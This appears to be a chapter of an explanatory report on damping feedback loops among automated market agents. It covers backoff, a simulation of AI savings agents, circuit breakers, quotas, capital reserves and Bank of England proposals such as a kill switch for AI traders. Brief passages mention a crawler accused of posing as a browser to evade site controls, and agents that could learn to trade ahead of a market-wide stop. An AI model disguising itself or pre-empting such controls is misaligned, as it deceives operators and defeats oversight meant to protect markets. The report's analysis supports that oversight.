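Only 9 of about 109 alarms are followed by a crash, or 8%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Whether 8% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Checking a trading program takes little effort and may be worth doing a hundred times to prevent nine crashes, but closing a market that often would itself do harm. A public alarm could also cause the crash it warns of, since investors who believe it have a reason to sell before others do.

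## Limiting a feedback loop and what the tests of each method show

An alarm that is wrong more than nine times out of ten is a poor reason to close a market, but some ways of weakening a feedback loop have few enough drawbacks to use all the time. Agents can spread out their actions or follow different rules. Exchanges can pause trading, and resource suppliers can charge for the resource, ration it or hold some in reserve. The evidence for these methods ranges from decades of use in computer networks to a single simulation.

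### Spreading actions over time

Suppose 10,000 agents all send a request to the same service at the same moment, once every 60 seconds. The service can answer 500 requests a second, so it is busy for 20 seconds and then idle for 40. If the agents give up after five seconds, 7,500 of them get no answer and try again together a minute later. But if each agent picks a random moment within the 60 seconds, about 167 requests arrive each second, a third of the service's capacity. That number typically varies by about 13 either way, so an overload is practically impossible. The agents send as many requests as before, but each waits 30 seconds longer on average.

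Spreading requests over a fixed period fails once there are too many agents. If 60,000 agents each sent one request over 60 seconds, 1,000 requests would arrive every second. Spreading them over 240 seconds would cut that to 250, but no agent knows how many others there are, so it can't work out how long the period should be. With randomised exponential backoff, an agent doesn't need to know, because it picks a random delay from a longer range each time its request fails.

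The method is best known from Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks. Computers originally shared one cable, and two messages sent at once destroyed each other. After a first collision, each computer waits either zero or one time slot, chosen at random. After a second it waits 0 to 3 slots, after a third 0 to 7, and so on up to 1,023. Two computers that have just collided therefore collide again with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the chance of three more collisions in a row is 1/64. More computers cause more collisions and so longer waits, so traffic adjusts to the number of users without anyone counting them. A learner in the retraining models had no similar signal to help it find a safe step size.

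Randomising the waits matters as much as lengthening them, because agents that fail together and then all wait exactly twice as long will fail together again. In 2015 Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, simulated clients competing to update one database record. With 100 clients, randomising the waits cut the number of calls by more than half compared with exponential backoff alone.

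Real networks provide stronger evidence. In October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, who described the collapse in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), found that computers were resending data too soon into a network that was already full. He changed their software to send less after each loss and wait longer before resending. Most internet traffic has since used versions of these rules.

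Backoff depends on cooperation, since an agent that never backs off gets served ahead of those that do. David Aldous proved in 1987 that if new users keep arriving at any steady rate, each with one message to send, exponential backoff eventually lets the backlog of unsent messages grow without limit. Real networks differ from this model because they have a limited number of users, and Ethernet also discards a message after 16 attempts.

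Waiting does more harm in a falling market than in a queue for a server. Wang and Saxena's simulated crash was shallower when agents decided at different intervals, but an owner whose agent waits while others sell gets a lower price. Owners therefore have little reason to adopt random delays unless everyone else does.

### Varying the rules that make agents sell

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026), the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli tests whether it helps to vary the agents' rules as well as their timing. He simulates AI agents that manage clients' savings and whose market views come from a few model providers. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, decides how much of each to hold, applies a risk check and trades. The part of returns due to outside news comes from real data for 1990–2022. The agents' trades move prices in proportion to the square root of the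 imbalance between buying and selling, so an imbalance four times as large moves a price twice as far.

The agents follow two kinds of automatic risk rule:

- Half of them have a volatility target. For a client who normally keeps 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 16%, the agent keeps only 12/16, or three quarters, of the shares.
- Three in ten have a loss rule. They sell half the client's shares once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

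Agents also trade more after a large price move, because that is when clients open the app.

Kohli measured the damage as "tail liquidation", the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trades that only one five-day period in a hundred exceeds. It was 0.6% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. A conventional automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed its clients monthly on staggered dates, caused a fall about half to two thirds as large.

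Kohli replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market and found that the agents worsened fast crashes most. The 2020 fall became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The low point of the 2008 crisis became slightly shallower, because the agents sold early and bought again before the bottom.

#### What reduced the selling

Kohli then changed one feature at a time and reran the same five years with the same clients and the same news:

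| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit on the agents' combined trades | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The limit takes effect when the agents' combined trades pass 20% of a normal day's volume, and it then caps them at 10%. On its own, it restricted trading on about 15% of days. When the agents also used varied rules and traded more slowly, they rarely sold together, so the limit restricted trading on only 0.7% of days.

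The best method depended on the risk rule. Where every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65% and spreading out trades cut it by 19%. Where every agent had a loss rule, spreading out trades cut it by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference. Volatility targets respond mainly to outside news that every agent sees, so slower trading doesn't remove the signal. A loss rule sells half a portfolio at once. Selling it gradually makes the price fall less, which makes it less likely to set off other agents' rules.

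The added stability did not seem to reduce clients' returns. In the main comparison, their returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs, rose by 0.36 percentage points a year (±0.34). But in 14 runs with altered assumptions, the change ranged from −1.03 to +2.73 points, and Kohli could not distinguish any of these changes from zero. The absence of a measurable cost therefore partly reflects imprecise measurement. The reduction in selling varied less, staying between 59% and 70% in all 14 runs.

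#### Whether different models help

Greater diversity among AI models made little difference to market-wide selling in Kohli's result, although many warnings about shared models suggest it as the remedy. An agent that prefers one share to another mostly moves money between the two, whereas a risk rule moves money out of shares altogether. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use, and at that concentration the views of Kohli's agents varied like those of about two independent investors. Even perfect diversity among providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the models also resemble one another.

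Diversity among providers protected the market against a fault at one of them. Five days of false pessimism from a provider that served 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, but the same fault at a provider that served 10% lowered it by 0.19%. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% regardless of the number of providers.

The finding that diversity doesn't reduce market-wide selling follows partly from how Kohli built the model. Providers differ only in their views of shares, and the risk rules use the same formulas whichever provider an agent uses. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the language model itself decided whether to sell after a fall, and mixing three models softened the crash. Using different models can therefore help when the models decide whether to sell, but it can do little when a common rule decides for them.

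Giving agents different information is a less predictable remedy than giving them different rules. In the fund game, private signals led the LLM investors to reason more alike, although they still split near the threshold.

#### An index for supervisors

Kohli also looked for a warning measure that a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's account. The fragility index is

price impact × market volatility × √(variability of the agents' combined trades) / (1 − g)

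where g is the loop gain, estimated from how far the agents' trades move the market and how they trade the day after it moves. Kohli simulated 240 markets with widely varying features, calculated the index from the first half of each and used it to forecast tail liquidation in the second half. He fitted the forecasting formula on 160 markets and tested it on the other 80. The table gives R², the share of the variation between the 80 markets that each measure predicted:

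| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of the agents' combined trades | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation of the agents' views | 0.12 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

A value below zero means the measure did slightly worse than forecasting the same average for every market. A supervisor who monitored only the number of providers would have learned nothing about this risk.

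Leaving out the loop gain did not make the index worse. Even in a harsher version, where prices moved in direct proportion to trades, every agent had a risk rule and agents held 20% of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which enlarges a shock by about 6%. Most of the selling in this model may therefore be a common reaction to outside news rather than to earlier sales, though the estimate could miss slow responses that work through measured volatility. The 63% reduction is better evidence about how to stop agents selling together than about how to stop a loop near g = 1.

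The index and the limit on trades both need totals from competing firms. Kohli proposes that each firm submit only a sum, with random noise added to the total to protect individual clients. The limit worked as well as with exact figures when the total covered ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered it on an extra 23% of days.

These results all come from one researcher's simulation. The index was tested on markets that share its assumption about price impact, so it might fit a real market less closely. The agents are formulas, not LLMs, and other investors appear only as part of the price rule, so they cannot sell ahead of the agents or withdraw strategically. Kohli wrote the software with help from the AI assistant Claude and released the code, so others can check it.

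### Pausing trading

A circuit breaker interrupts the loop by temporarily stopping everyone from reacting. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Individual shares have a separate five-minute pause, which Wang and Saxena simulated.

During a pause, buyers have time to find money and check for news, and programs that sell in response to each new price receive no new prices. In the 2010 Flash Crash, futures prices began to recover shortly after a five-second pause. The market-wide rule took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the index did not go on to fall by 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended and calmed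 the market. But nobody can know how those days would have gone without the pauses. On 16 March, the pause began almost as soon as the market opened, and the index still ended the day 12% lower.

Pausing trading in individual shares can distort prices when the whole market falls. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. With so many securities paused at different times, they could not do this reliably, and some funds traded far below that value.

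#### The rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to trading halts is that traders who expect one will sell before it starts. Someone who needs cash today, or who has borrowed to buy shares, can't risk being unable to sell. Each early sale brings the halt closer and gives others more reason to hurry, much as each withdrawal does in a bank run. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors reduce their borrowing as the limit approaches because they could not adjust their holdings during a halt. Prices fall and become more volatile, and the market is more likely to reach the limit than it would be without the rule.

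In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day when it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it reached both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the fall from 5% to 7% took about two minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that some investors had traded early because of it.

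The speed of those second falls fits the objection, but investors also had other reasons to sell, because the yuan was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. The index rose about 2% on the first day without the rule and fell about 5% on the next, so a steep fall could happen without it.

The limits were also very close together. After the first pause, a fall of two more percentage points would close the market, whereas the first two US limits were six percentage points apart. Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when the limits were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow, or about 4.5% and 7%. Trading paused for half an hour at the first limit, and the market reached the second about 25 minutes after reopening. Regulators widened the limits the following year. These few cases suggest that widely spaced limits cause less of a rush to sell,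 but the crises differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Simulations provide little evidence about this objection. Wang and Saxena's automatic halt worked well, but neither their traders nor Kohli's agents anticipate a limit on trading.

### Charging for use

A charge makes each agent pay for the delay or damage it causes others. In the earlier side-street example, 260 cars an hour turned off the main road, twice the best number of 130. With 130 cars on the side street, each extra car delays the others by a twentieth of a minute each, or 6.5 minutes in total. A charge worth 6.5 minutes of a driver's time would stop any more drivers from turning off. Drivers who paid it would be no better off than those on the main road, because the charge would equal the value of the time they saved. Whoever collected the money would get the gain, so residents and drivers would benefit only if they got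 some of it back.

Stockholm's congestion charge is unusually well tested because the city introduced it, removed it and then brought it back. During a trial from January to July 2006, traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended, and traffic fell by a similar amount after the charge became permanent in August 2007. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all three changes. The result applies to drivers, who can take a bus or travel at another time, whereas a fund that has to repay a loan today would probably sell even if the charge were high.

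### Sharing out a fixed total

Quotas limit use directly, but a quota on the group's total can make its members race to use the resource. In the lake example, five agents could together take 50 units a month without depleting the stock. If the only rule is that fishing stops at 50, each agent gains by fishing faster than the others. A limit of 10 units per agent removes that incentive.

Until 1995, Alaska's halibut fishery limited the total catch but not each owner's share. So many boats competed for the catch that in the main areas the season shrank to two or three days a year. After regulators gave each owner a share, the season lasted about eight months. Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). By 2003, collapse was about half as common in fisheries with individual quotas. Governments did not assign quotas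 at random, so part of the difference may come from better management in general.

If the service that answers 500 requests a second gave 10,000 agents equal quotas, each could send one request every 20 seconds. This wastes capacity whenever some agents have no requests to send. It also requires the operator to identify each agent. An owner could get ten quotas by opening ten accounts, and a crawler could pose as an ordinary browser, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity's crawler of doing.

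### Margins set in calm periods

In the worked example of funds that borrow, the tighter leverage limit was the safest if it had always applied, but the most dangerous if lenders imposed it during the fall. A constant margin therefore needs to be high enough in calm years that lenders have no reason to raise it in a crisis. This means a fund with capital of 20 can hold assets of only 80 instead of 100, even in calm years.

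Historical data give less support for raising margins than the model does. The Federal Reserve changed the required margin on US share purchases more than 20 times between 1934 and 1974. Hsieh and Miller, in *Margin Regulation and Stock Market Volatility* (1990), found no convincing evidence that higher margins had made prices less volatile, and disputed Hardouvelis's earlier finding that they had. But because the margin kept changing, these data don't show the effect of keeping a high margin in place for decades.

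Some UK markets still have almost no margin. In gilt repo, investors borrow cash against UK government bonds. A haircut, which serves the same purpose as a margin, is the part of the bond's value that the lender will not lend. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026), haircuts are low and often zero on deals that don't pass through a clearing house. With no haircut, an investor can borrow a bond's full value, so the loan itself puts no limit on leverage.

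### Reserves promised in advance

Extra supply weakens a loop by making the environment respond less to the same actions. For the leveraged funds, halving market depth doubled the loop gain. A buyer committed to maintaining depth would prevent that increase if it kept its commitment when prices were falling.

UK banks have to hold such a reserve of extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, which is currently 2% of their UK lending weighted by risk. The Bank of England can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks don't protect themselves by lending less, and it did so after the Brexit referendum and at the start of the pandemic.

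From 2000, Spain made banks set money aside in good years to cover later losses. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) compared loans from different banks to the same firms after the 2008 crisis began. Banks that had held one percentage point more in reserves before the crisis gave a firm about nine percentage points more credit. Because the comparison was between loans to the same firm, the difference can't be explained by banks with larger reserves having healthier customers.

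Owners of a reserve may also refuse to use it. UK banks hold more capital than the rules require, sometimes by several percentage points, partly because they see obstacles to using their buffers. The Bank of England plans to make the buffers easier to use and to reduce banks' total capital requirements.

Spare capacity is a poor way to handle requests that all arrive at once. To answer 10,000 simultaneous requests within one second, the service would need 20 times its present capacity, which would sit idle for the other 59 seconds of each minute. Random delays solve the same problem with half a minute's wait.

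### Proposals for AI agents in finance

The Bank of England has started to ask whether existing safeguards will suffice for AI traders. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, outlined the work in June 2026 in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

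On 4 June, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced an experiment in which LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market alongside agents that follow fixed rules. It gave no results. Both kinds of agent face the same conditions, so comparing them could show whether LLMs add to the correlation between decisions or merely repeat what simple rules already do.

Breeden suggested two remedies the work could explore. One is to include public policy aims in agents' goals. It would not be enough for agents to understand their effect on the market, since the planning speculators that Dou and Goldstein describe used that understanding to profit from bubbles. The other is a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September the Bank's governor went further and called for a kill switch, according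 to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

These ideas have a different status from the rules that already apply:

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| General UK standards for banks' models, which also cover AI | In force |
| Countercyclical capital buffer of 2% | In force |
| Minimum haircuts on gilt repo | Proposed, with a plan due in the first half of 2027 |
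| Public policy aims in agents' goals | Idea for research |
| Market-wide stop for faulty AI models | Idea for research |

The general standards date from 2023 and do not depend on the technology a bank uses. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to members of Parliament, Breeden (2026) rejected their charge that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened, and said it continued to review whether AI needed further safeguards. By November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that agents could together destabilise markets even if each did what its owner intended. The committee said someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate, but did not propose a specific safeguard.

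A market-wide stop would face the problem seen in China if agents learned to trade before it took effect. It could also do damage. In a discussion recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some outside experts and firms worried that a kill switch might shut down critical functions. The group also discussed whether agents act too fast for the usual human checks to work before anyone presses the switch. To stop only the faulty agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. The Bank of England has called for that kind of traceability for agents that act for consumers, so that others can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permission.

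Few firms have yet given agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey doesn't measure the money involved, so it doesn't show how much these agents could move a market.

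Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This may prevent mistakes and slow the sudden movements of deposits that the Financial Policy Committee fears. But customers who rely on an agent to pay bills or move savings lose that service, even if their agent caused no trouble.
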